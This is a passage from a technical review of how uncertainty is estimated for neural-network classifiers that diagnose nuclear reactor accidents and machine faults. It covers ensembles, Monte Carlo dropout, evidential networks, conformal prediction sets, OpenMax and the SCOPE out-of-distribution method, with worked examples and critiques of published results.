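| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.132 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.102 | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
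| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Socrates loss beat plain cross-entropy in five of the six rows, but overall it did no better than cross-entropy followed by a single temperature. The accuracies of these two methods were within a point of each other. (The focal-loss result on SVHN is poor partly because some training runs failed.) Socrates loss needs no separate correction afterwards, which would help where calibration runs are scarce, but Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues used validation data to choose γ and a, and the best values differed between data sets.

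Adding temperature scaling to the Socrates networks raised their ECE in every case, for example from 0.035 to 0.094 on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling being designed for overconfident networks, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence.

The "unknown" output also makes it harder to decide which probability to display. If the network gives 0.5 to LOCA, 0.2 to SGTR and 0.3 to "unknown", a developer could display LOCA at 50 per cent, or divide by the 0.7 given to the listed accidents and display 71 per cent. The developer would have to test which figure is more accurate. The 0.3 is not the probability of an accident missing from the list, because the network learned this output from hard examples of the listed types. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues describe the loss's performance under distribution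 shift as an open question.

### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed estimating uncertainty by training each network with a proper loss and averaging the networks' outputs.

Averaging the probabilities from several networks lowers confidence only where the networks disagree. If one network gives a LOCA a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.30, the average is 0.64. If both give it 0.98, the average is also 0.98, even if both are wrong. Networks trained on the same simulated runs can make the same mistake.

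Averaging can also make an ensemble underconfident. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, because the members may give their highest probabilities to different accident types. Suppose every member is calibrated, with an average confidence and accuracy of 90 per cent, and the ensemble is right 93 per cent of the time. Its average confidence is then at most 90 per cent, at least 3 percentage points below its accuracy. Averaging improves calibration most when the members are overconfident, and a developer may still need to fit a temperature to the averaged outputs.

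Disagreement carries information that the average hides. Two networks that both give 0.64 produce the same display as the pair above, but for a different reason: the readings themselves may fit both accidents. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data won't remove it. Disagreement between networks is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. One way to separate them uses entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero for a certain diagnosis and highest for an even split:

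disagreement = entropy of the average output − average entropy of the separate outputs

If SGTR is the only other type, this is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 for the pair that gave 0.98 and 0.30, and zero for the pair in which both gave 0.64.

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same separation with networks that predict the readings of a healthy machine. A large gap between predicted and actual readings counts as a fault only if the networks' predictions are similar. If the predictions differ too much, the program reports that the case is out of range. An accident-type classifier could also show this disagreement next to its percentage, but the disagreement isn't a probability of error.

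### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout, which Furlong and colleagues tried on the Catawba data, imitates an ensemble using one trained network. It runs the network many times on the same input, with different units switched off each time, and averages the outputs. The spread of the outputs measures disagreement between passes. Under certain assumptions, this approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The developer trains only one network, but each diagnosis takes many passes.

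The spread depends heavily on a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose that a logit gap of 4 between LOCA and SGTR is the sum of 100 equal contributions of 0.04, and that each pass drops a share r of them and scales up the rest to compensate. The variance of the gap is

[r/(1 − r)] × 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 × r/(1 − r)

The standard deviation is 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.4 with r = 0.5, so the apparent uncertainty triples even though the training data are the same. Even at the higher rate, the averaged probability of a LOCA falls only from 98.2 to about 98.1 per cent. If the original gap was wrong, nearly all the passes will repeat the error because they share the same trained weights.

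This fits the small gain in calibration at Catawba. A developer can choose the r that gives the best calibration on held-out runs, but r then becomes one more number fitted to scarce data.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They measured how accuracy and calibration changed as the data became less like the training data. Since then, researchers studying machines have more often tested whether the methods detect unfamiliar data.

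Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, used vibration data from bearings in one healthy and five faulty conditions. They left each of the six conditions out of training in turn, and flagged a window of data as untrustworthy if the entropy of its averaged output was unusually high compared with data from the conditions used in training.

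| Method | Unfamiliar windows flagged | Familiar windows flagged | Training time | Time for the whole test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 71.4% | 9.0% | 240 s | 13.7 s |
| Bayesian network, 10 samples | 70.4% | 14.9% | 266 s | 15.3 s |
| Four networks of one design | 93.9% | 14.6% | 688 s | 5.7 s |
| Four networks of two designs | 97.5% | 10.3% | 640 s | 5.5 s |

The ensembles found more of the unfamiliar windows and needed fewer passes. The running times hardly matter for a reactor, since even the slowest method took less than five milliseconds per window. The dropout network and the ensembles also had different layers, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the method. The random split put overlapping windows from the same recordings into both the training and test sets.

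Jalayer and colleagues didn't report calibration errors. A high detection rate can't replace them, because the percentages can be badly overconfident even when entropy separates familiar windows from unfamiliar ones, as it did here. For the ensemble of two designs, the highest entropy cutoff was 0.0098, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.9 per cent, so a window could count as untrustworthy while the display still showed a near-certain fault.

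Noise was harder to detect. The same ensemble flagged 87 to 100 per cent of windows with strong noise, depending on the kind of noise, but only 48 to 59 per cent of those with slight noise. The dropout network flagged 19 to 38 per cent of the slightly noisy windows. The models may still have diagnosed some of the unflagged windows correctly, so these figures don't give the rate of confident errors.

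### A reactor's digital twin outside its training data

Nuclear researchers have used ensembles and Bayesian networks mostly to predict quantities. *Bayesian optimized deep ensemble for uncertainty quantification of deep neural networks* (2024) combines twenty networks to model how coolant separates into hot and cold layers in a sodium-cooled reactor. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for reliable health monitoring in safety-critical energy systems* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) is closer to diagnosis. It gives every network weight a probability distribution and tests the network on known and unknown scenarios, partly with a public nuclear accident simulator.

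Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, tested whether disagreement between predictions shows that a digital twin is operating outside the conditions covered by its training data, and they give detailed counts. A digital twin is a program that tracks the state of a real system from its measurements. Theirs estimates the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel, which no sensor measures directly, during a simulated coolant pump slowdown in Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor.

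In the first test, Wang and colleagues ran a simple network 10,000 times with dropout, switching off a random tenth of its units each time. For comparison, they used Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to the training steps and saves many versions of the network. They accepted a prediction if the disagreement among the outputs was within the 99th percentile for the training data, and called it accurate if its error was within the 99th percentile of training errors. The second test used more complicated accidents and ten recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next.

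| Test | Accurate, accepted | Inaccurate, flagged | Inaccurate, accepted | Accurate, flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network, dropout | 4,098 | 6,251 | 125 | 197 |
| Simple network, Langevin sampling | 3,264 | 7,203 | 150 | 54 |
| Ten recurrent networks | 2,990 | 7,151 | 978 | 459 |
| Ten recurrent networks, tuned cutoffs | 5,687 | 5,802 | 3 | 86 |

Dropout let through 2 per cent of the inaccurate predictions, and the ensemble let through 12 per cent in the harder test. The two methods were tested differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that dropout is better. On the harder accidents, the ensemble separated good predictions from bad ones better than Langevin sampling did.

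The near-perfect results in the last row come from cutoffs that Wang and colleagues tuned on the same simulations they used to score them. The tuning also relaxed the error limit to 1.5 °C, which moved about 2,300 predictions from "inaccurate" to "accurate". The best cutoff for disagreement was far above anything seen in the training data, so a developer without examples of unfamiliar accidents could not have found it. The counts are of time steps, which came from only 14 simulated accidents in the second test.

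Even when the disagreement gave a useful ranking, its size could also be wrong. On accidents similar to the training data, dropout often gave a standard deviation of about 13.5 °C, but most errors were below 5 °C. If the errors had followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, about 70 per cent would have exceeded 5 °C.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both the probabilities and their uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of logits for softmax, it outputs a number e_k, zero or larger, for each of K accident types. This is the "evidence" for that type. Adding one gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over all possible sets of probabilities for the K types:

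α_k = e_k + 1, with total A = Σ_k α_k

The other quantities follow from these:

expected probability of type k = α_k/A

belief in type k = e_k/A

total uncertainty u = K/A

The beliefs and u add up to one. Each expected probability is the belief in that type plus an equal share of the uncertainty, u/K. With three accident types:

| Evidence for LOCA, SGTR, MSLB | Expected probabilities | Beliefs | Uncertainty u |
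| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 12, 2, 0 | 0.76, 0.18, 0.06 | 0.71, 0.12, 0 | 0.18 |
| 120, 20, 0 | 0.85, 0.15, 0.01 | 0.84, 0.14, 0 | 0.02 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.49, 0 | 0.03 |

The first row represents ignorance, and the last represents strong evidence that the accident is one of two types. More evidence also narrows the distribution, so the standard deviation of the LOCA probability falls from 0.10 in the second row to 0.03 in the third.

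The network's outputs are called "evidence", but the formulas don't tie them to a number of accidents, so the network can produce strong evidence for a wrong type. The evidence needed for a given confidence also grows with the number of types. If all the evidence favours one type, an expected probability of 0.98 requires 97 units with three types and 1,175 with 25. A network that hasn't learned to produce such large numbers will report low confidence even in easy cases.

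In *Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Multi-Abnormal Events in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2025) simulated a pressurised water reactor that produces 1,400 megawatts of electricity. Their data have 25 classes, normal operation and 24 abnormal events such as a steam generator tube leak, with 50 runs of 60 seconds each. Depending on the settings, their system named single events correctly in 96.4 to 100 per cent of cases. Its average evidential confidence in the correct event was lower, ranging from 0.63 for normal operation to 0.75, so the system may have been underconfident.

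Cho and Lee describe these values as consistently high. But if the evidential outputs were as accurate as the diagnoses, the values would be underconfident by at least 20 percentage points when read as probabilities. They appear to be beliefs, which are lower than expected probabilities, but with 25 classes the conversion adds at most 0.015. The comparison is indirect because the diagnoses came from a separate classifier, which measures how close a window lies to typical examples of each event, and the paper gives neither the accuracy of the evidential outputs nor an ECE.

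When two events happened at once, the model usually divided its confidence between them. Turbine control valve failure was an exception, because the model assigned most of the evidence to it. When this failure coincided with a steam generator tube leak, the average confidence was 0.70 for the valve failure and 0.07 for the leak. An operator who read these numbers as probabilities could dismiss a real leak.

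Theoretical work casts doubt on the uncertainty value too. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) argues that the Dirichlet distribution should match a reference distribution, which roughly describes how much the fitted probabilities would vary from one training set to another. It concludes from theory and experiments that evidential methods don't achieve this. A value of u = 0.18 can still help rank cases, but it doesn't measure how much the network has left to learn.

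*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies a training problem in evidential networks that turn each raw output z into evidence with max(0, z). If every raw output for a training window is below zero, the evidence is zero for all types and stays at zero after a small change in the weights. The slope of the loss is therefore zero, and the network learns nothing from that window, even though it most needs to learn from windows without any evidence.

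## Lists of possible accidents and a "don't know" answer

Instead of a percentage, a display can list every accident type that remains plausible, such as "LOCA or SGTR", or report that the readings fit none of the types. Conformal prediction builds lists (prediction sets) that contain the true accident at a rate the developer chooses. It works even with a badly calibrated classifier, but only for accidents like those in the calibration set. For an accident type absent from the training data, the display needs a "don't know" answer, which requires a measure of how closely the readings resemble the training data.

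### Building the list

Split conformal prediction starts with a trained classifier and a calibration set. The usual version, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe it, has three steps:

1. Give each calibration run a score, which is one minus the softmax output for its true accident type. If the accident is a LOCA and its output is 0.867, the score is 0.133.
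2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error target, such as 0.05.
3. For a new accident, list every type whose score (one minus its output) is no higher than the threshold.

With the 142 calibration runs in the SCOPE study and an error target of 5 per cent, 143 × 0.95 is 135.85, so the threshold is the 136th smallest score. Suppose that this score is 0.90. The list then contains every type with an output of at least 0.10:

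| Output for LOCA | Output for SGTR | Output for MSLB | List |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.982 | 0.017 | 0.001 | LOCA |
| 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | LOCA, SGTR |
| 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.150 | LOCA, SGTR, MSLB |

The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the 142 calibration runs, which means that every order of the 143 runs is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 143 places from smallest to largest. The list contains the true accident when the score takes one of the first 136 places, which has a probability of 136/143, or 95.1 per cent. This probability doesn't depend on the quality of the softmax outputs. Poor outputs make the lists longer but don't make them miss the true accident more often.

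Overconfidence may not make the lists longer. If there are only two accident types and overfitting doubles every logit, the lowest output included on a list falls from 0.10 to 0.012, and every list stays the same. For the same reason, temperature scaling has no effect on the lists when there are two types, though it can change them somewhat when there are three or more.

A lower error target gives longer lists, but a very accurate classifier can produce empty ones. If 136 of the 142 calibration runs give the true type an output of at least 0.99, the threshold is at most 0.01, and a new run with a top output of 0.97 gets an empty list. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) treats the empty list as a special case, since shorter lists are otherwise better. The top output here is only slightly lower than usual, but a crew might take the empty list to mean that the accident is unknown.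 The developer can avoid this by always including the type with the highest output, which cannot lower the share of lists that contain the true accident.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 95 per cent is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as many new accidents, but a developer has only one calibration set. If the runs are independent, the true rate for a threshold based on 142 of them falls between about 91.8 and 97.7 per cent nine times in ten. For one calibration set in 20, the lists would miss the true accident in more than 8 per cent of new runs, and the developer wouldn't know. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that users can easily overlook that such guarantees depend on large calibration sets or repeated recalibration.

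The guarantee is also an average over accident types. Suppose four types are equally common, and the list always contains the true type when the accident is a LOCA, MSLB or feedwater line break, but only 80 per cent of the time when it is an SGTR. The lists still meet the 95 per cent target. In a plant where SGTRs made up 70 per cent of these accidents, the same lists would contain the true type only 86 per cent of the time.

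The guarantee also does not apply separately to short lists. Suppose 60 of 100 lists have one entry and 40 have two, and the true accident is on 55 of the one-entry lists and all of the two-entry lists. Overall, 95 per cent of the lists contain the true accident. But a crew that acts whenever it sees a single entry is right in 55 of 60 cases, or 92 per cent. In the earlier cost example, where acting without a check was the better choice only above 95 per cent, this crew should have checked first.

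Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, note that no method can guarantee the right rate for every kind of case. To check whether the rate varies between cases, they propose training a second classifier to predict whether a list contains the true answer. If its predictions beat a constant prediction of 95 per cent, the rate varies. A test on 143 accident runs would supply only about seven lists without the true accident, very few for the second classifier to learn from.

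Finally, the guarantee requires exchangeable runs. Calibration runs from a simulator are not exchangeable with accidents in a plant that has noisier sensors, a different mix of break sizes or a crew that intervenes.

### A separate threshold for each accident type

A developer can meet the target for each accident type by setting a threshold from that type's calibration runs alone. The list then includes SGTR whenever its score is no higher than the SGTR threshold, which happens in at least 95 per cent of true SGTRs. This guarantee still holds if accident frequencies change, as long as each type produces the same kinds of readings. The developer can also set a stricter target for a severe accident than for a mild one.

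Separate thresholds need more data. With about 35 runs for each of SCOPE's four families, the position formula selects the 35th smallest score, which is the largest, so a single unusual run sets the threshold and may make the lists much longer. With fewer than 19 runs of a type, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores. The guarantee then holds only if that type is put on every list, so NPPAD's six single-run categories would appear on all of them.

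### Prediction sets in fault diagnosis

Bùi's *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems* shows that a 95 per cent guarantee can easily refer to the wrong thing. The data come from a hydraulic test rig with a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator (a pressure store), each in one of three or four conditions. There are 144 possible combinations of these conditions, and the rig ran at least ten steady one-minute cycles in each.

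Bùi first built a separate 95 per cent list for each component, then set a single threshold from the worst score in each block of ten cycles. The table gives averages over 30 random divisions of the data. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Classifier and threshold | All four true conditions listed, one cycle | All four listed throughout ten cycles | Combinations left, out of 144 |
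| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, separate | 81.8% | 54.6% | 2.5 |
| Random forest, whole block | 98.5% | 94.6% | 13.7 |
| Logistic regression, separate | 81.7% | 49.9% | 3.8 |
| Logistic regression, whole block | 99.4% | 97.1% | 103.9 |

The same problem affects an accident display that updates its list every ten seconds. If the developer sets the threshold from one window per run at a fixed time, the true accident may drop off the list at some other time in far more than 5 per cent of runs. Scoring each calibration run by its worst window fixes this but makes the lists longer. With logistic regression, Bùi's block method met its target mostly because it ruled out very few accident types.

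The separate lists also left no possible combination in 8 to 10 per cent of cycles, and Bùi recommends that a monitoring system call for human attention when this happens. The random forest's block rate fell from 94.6 to 83.0 per cent on cycles in which the rig had not yet settled, because these cycles weren't exchangeable with the steady ones used for calibration. The study is a preprint, and an AI tool helped with its code and text, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

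Ci, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*, applied conformal prediction to the machines that switch railway tracks, with an error target of 5 per cent. They correctly explain that the guarantee concerns the share of lists that contain the true fault over many predictions. But they tell maintenance staff to read "60% confidence" in friction and "40%" in a power-supply fault as a guide to which is more likely, although the lists don't provide such percentages. They don't report how often the lists contained the true fault or how long the lists were, so readers can't judge whether the method worked.

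### People given lists

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on 450 people, who each did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and others saw a prediction set whose length varied. The researchers matched the error rates of the two kinds of list and told people how often the lists contained the right answer.

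On all three tasks, people with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people with top-three lists. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1 per cent with the sets and 55.4 per cent with the lists. The sets were shorter, with 1.7 to 2.5 entries on average, and their length indicated how difficult each case was for the model. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up, a less efficient method lowered accuracy for emotions to 56.9 per cent, with sets averaging 2.8 entries instead of 2.5.

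The prediction sets didn't consistently make people faster, though, and on two of the three tasks people using them were less accurate than the model alone. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2 per cent of the time. People also tended to do worse with the sets than without help on kinds of objects that the model recognised poorly. Control-room operators could likewise do worse with the sets on an accident type that the classifier recognises poorly.

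Nobody in this experiment saw the model's probabilities, so it didn't compare lists with percentages. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) made that comparison with 600 people, who labelled photographs from a thousand categories. Some saw the model's top answer with its softmax probability, some saw the top ten answers with their probabilities, and some saw a prediction set. On easy photographs, the sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on photographs altered by blur, frost or snow, especially when the sets were short.

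On the 20 hardest altered photographs in the experiment, the top ten answers included the right label eight times and the prediction sets included it 18 times, but those sets had about 60 entries on average. A list of NPPAD categories could have at most 18 entries, and even a list of all 18 would not help a crew identify the accident.

It is also unclear how the crew should use a list, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a prediction set "underdefined". If the display shows "LOCA or SGTR", the crew knows to look for evidence that separates the two, such as radioactivity in the steam. But if it has to choose before that evidence arrives, it needs to know whether the odds are even or 50 to 1, which requires a calibrated probability.

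### Why rescaling cannot handle an unknown accident

None of these lists can contain an accident type that the classifier was not trained on. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) examines what guarantee remains when lists can include only labels already observed. If one accident in ten is of an unknown type, lists that contain the true type for 95 per cent of known accidents contain it for only 85.5 per cent of all accidents. With three known types, the largest softmax output is always at least one third, so a cutoff of 0.10 never produces an empty list, and the list for an unknown accident contains at least one wrong type.

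Softmax has the same difficulty, because its outputs have to sum to one even in an unknown accident, when the right probability for every listed type is zero. Temperature, vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling all keep that total, so no choice of their parameters can make the outputs right. At best, they could spread the probability evenly across the listed types, which would look the same as a tie between known accidents.

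Softmax also discards information that could reveal an unknown accident. It uses only the differences between logits, which show how well each accident type fits the readings relative to the others, but not whether any of them fits well. In the earlier model with one reading, that reading averages +1 in an SGTR and −1 in a LOCA, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading of 3 gives a logit difference of 24, and the display shows "SGTR, 100 per cent". Only about one SGTR in 30,000 would produce a reading that high, so an unknown accident or a broken sensor might be a much better explanation. A temperature of 2 still leaves the SGTR probability above 99.99 per cent.

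### Confidence far from the training data

In 2019, Hein and co-authors proved a general version of this result for networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. As Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) summarise the theorem in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, multiplying an input by a large enough number can push the network's confidence as close to 100 per cent as one likes. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and once the multiplier is large enough, the multiplied input stays within one piece and the logits change in proportion to the multiplier. If one logit rises faster than the others, the gap between them grows without limit, and dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only slows that growth.

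The theorem doesn't show that a plausible unknown accident would produce such an extreme input. Instruments have limited ranges, and no accident multiplies every reading by a thousand. Pearce and colleagues make a similar point about photographs, whose pixels have a maximum brightness.

They also partly defend softmax. Researchers often measure how well a method detects unfamiliar data by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across image collections and networks, softmax confidence alone scored from 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

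Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why softmax does this well. First, training evenly spaces the directions for different classes, 120 degrees apart when there are three, which leaves plenty of space near the boundaries between classes, where confidence is low. Second, deep networks learn to respond to the features that distinguish their training classes. Unfamiliar images usually have fewer of these features, or have them in odd combinations, so the last layer responds more weakly. This shrinks the logits, as a temperature above 1 does.

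When softmax confidence failed on photographs, it was mainly because unfamiliar images produced the same last-layer features as familiar ones. Extreme inputs of the kind in Hein's theorem mattered less. This is a concern for accident diagnosis because different accidents share physical effects, such as falling pressure in the primary loop. A high AUROC also doesn't mean the percentages are right. Even when the scores separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, a display can show a probability near 100% for a wrong type, as the bearing ensembles demonstrated.

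### The 1995 proposal

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued that a classifier for a nuclear plant should answer "don't-know" when an event is unlike those in its training data. To do so, it needs a measure of how close the new readings are to that data, which the multilayer perceptron, then the most popular kind of neural network, did not provide.

Bartal and colleagues used a probabilistic neural network, which compares a new case with every stored training example and adds up the similarities for each accident type. If the total is small for all types, nothing in the training data resembles the new case. The most similar stored examples can also help explain a diagnosis to the operator. They demonstrated the network on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, a pressurised water reactor in California, and combined successive diagnoses of the same event to make the answer more accurate and consistent.

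*Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* also starts from the observation that ordinary neural networks cannot answer "do not know". In *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in classifiers that diagnose pump faults from vibration.

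### OpenMax

OpenMax adds an "unknown" output to a finished classifier without retraining it. It assumes that an unknown accident will produce an unusual set of logits. Kim and colleagues applied it to their LOCA, SGTR and MSLB data. The preparation uses the training windows that the network classifies correctly:

1. For each accident type, average the logits of its windows to get a typical set of logits.
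2. Measure how far each window's logits lie from the average for its type. The distance takes account of both the size and the direction of the difference.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances for each type. The developer chooses how many distances to include.

For a new window, the method measures the distance from its logits to each type's average. The fitted curve turns each distance into a number ω_k between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the window looks typical of type k and close to 1 if it looks too far away. OpenMax then takes part of each logit z_k and gives it to the unknown type:

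new logit for type k = (1 − ω_k) z_k

logit for "unknown" = Σ_k ω_k z_k

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a network trained only on LOCAs and SGTRs gives a window a logit of 6 for LOCA and 1 for SGTR. Ordinary softmax would then assign LOCA a probability of 99 per cent.

| ω for LOCA | ω for SGTR | LOCA | SGTR | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.974 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
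| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.995 |

The "unknown" output is not a calibrated probability. The formula uses no data from unknown accidents, and its result depends on the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy training doesn't determine. For example, logits of 3 and −2 have the same softmax outputs as 6 and 1, but with the ω values in the second row, 3 and −2 give "unknown" only 0.46.

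Kim and colleagues withheld each of the three accident types in turn and trained a network on the other two. They did this with three activation functions (the formula that each unit applies to its input), which made nine networks. All nine classified the accident types they had trained on with 100 per cent accuracy. The table shows how many windows of the withheld type OpenMax identified as unknown:

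| Withheld type | ELU network | ReLU network | tanh network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSLB | 99.06% | 37.77% | 89.38% |
| SGTR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LOCA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seven of the nine networks detected more than 99 per cent of the steam line break windows as unknown, and adding OpenMax lowered accuracy on the known types by at most 1.4 percentage points. But the ReLU network labelled 62 per cent of the windows as LOCAs or SGTRs. A developer could not have foreseen this from its accuracy on known accidents, which was 100 per cent for every network before OpenMax was added. Kim and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to further research.

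Even the good results are probably optimistic, because Kim and colleagues chose the number of extreme distances that gave the best average accuracy, and that average included the withheld type. In their earlier paper, the best number varied with the type withheld: 50 for MSLB, 30 for SGTR and 120 for LOCA. A developer can't tune the setting on an unknown accident, so Kim and colleagues suggest withholding known types as a substitute.

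Kim and colleagues also appear to have split windows rather than whole runs between training and testing, which makes the 100 per cent accuracy on known types easier to achieve. This doesn't affect the detection of withheld types, whose runs were all absent from training, but the MSLB windows come from only 36 accidents. Each window covers five minutes and starts at least five minutes after the reactor trip, so the results don't cover diagnosis in the first ten minutes.

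### SCOPE

*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* combines the two ideas in this section by measuring distance from the training data and setting the threshold with conformal prediction. The SCOPE network maps each window to a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Training moves windows from the same accident family closer together and windows from different families further apart. A new window's score is based on the angle between its point and that of its fifth-nearest training window. A run's score is its highest window score, and the method answers "don't know" if this exceeds the threshold.

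SCOPE sets its threshold using calibration runs of known accidents, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed unknown accidents. If the runs are exchangeable, SCOPE wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of known accidents at a 5 per cent target, even though each run has many windows that could trigger a rejection.

Besides the four known families, the test included five unknown ones with 82 to 101 runs each. The table gives AUROC for several scores calculated from the same network, averaged over five training runs. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of each class, adjusted for the class's spread in each direction.

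| Score | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| OpenMax | 0.758 |
| Largest softmax output | 0.784 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 |
| SCOPE's nearest-neighbour distance | 0.884 |

The softmax figure is near the bottom of the range that Pearce and colleagues found for photographs. But SCOPE's network learned from distances between windows rather than with ordinary cross-entropy, so a conventional classifier might have scored differently. The standard deviation between training runs was also 0.05 to 0.09, larger than most of the differences between the four comparison methods.

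SCOPE wrongly rejected 3.8 per cent of known accidents, against a target of 5 per cent, and detected 80.9 per cent of runs from the five unknown families. It detected nearly every rod withdrawal, rod insertion, load rejection and letdown line break, usually in the first available window, but only 8.8 per cent of moderator dilutions, in which the boron concentration in the reactor's coolant slowly falls and the nuclear reaction speeds up.

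Even the 8.8 per cent may overstate how reliably the method detects this accident. The standard deviation over the five training runs was 19.7 percentage points, which is what one would get if one run detected 44 per cent of the moderator dilutions and the other four detected none. The SCOPE paper attributes the failure to the slow change in the readings, which keeps most windows close to those of known accidents.

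When the researcher withheld each known family in turn, SCOPE detected nearly all the LOCAs, SGTRs and feedwater line breaks, but only 36 per cent of the MSLBs. Kim and colleagues' ReLU network had almost the same trouble with MSLBs. According to the SCOPE paper, steam line breaks are hard to detect because they resemble the other accidents, particularly SGTRs. Physical similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues' ELU network detected 99 per cent of MSLBs after training on LOCAs and SGTRs, although on a different simulator.

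### The cost of a stricter target

SCOPE tightens the error target before it sets the final threshold. It divides the calibration runs into halves, sets a threshold on each half and counts the false alarms on the other. It then calculates a safety margin from a cautious estimate of the false-alarm rate and divides the error target by that margin. The average margin of 1.52 reduces a target of 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent, which moves the threshold from the 136th smallest score to about the 139th.

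| Target for false alarms | Measured false alarms | Unknown accidents detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 82.8% |

At a 1 per cent target, the method never answers "don't know" because the 142 available calibration runs are too few for a finite threshold. A target of α requires at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 99 at 1 per cent, but the method divides the target by a margin, which raises this number. The SCOPE paper says that 222 runs would be necessary, assuming a margin of 2.22. With the reported average margin of 1.52, about 151 would be enough, only nine more than are available. Without the margin, the 142 runs are sufficient, and the method gave 1.0 per cent false alarms and detected 63 per cent of unknown accidents.

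The margin is a rule of thumb for small departures from exchangeability, and the SCOPE paper warns that it doesn't protect against arbitrary differences between the simulator and a plant. Known simulated runs lie extremely close to the training data, so a little extra sensor noise could push a real LOCA over the threshold, and the method would answer "don't know" to an accident it should recognise. This is less dangerous than naming the wrong accident with confidence, but a crew would soon stop using a classifier that rejected everything.

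Even without such differences, most "don't know" answers could come from known accidents. Suppose one accident in 100 is of an unknown type and SCOPE's rates hold. Among 10,000 accidents, it would reject about 81 of the 100 unknown ones and 376 of the 9,900 known ones. Only about 18 per cent of its "don't know" answers would come from unknown accidents. The display should therefore show that the classifier can't identify the accident, not that the accident is new. In either case, the crew has reason to use function-based procedures.

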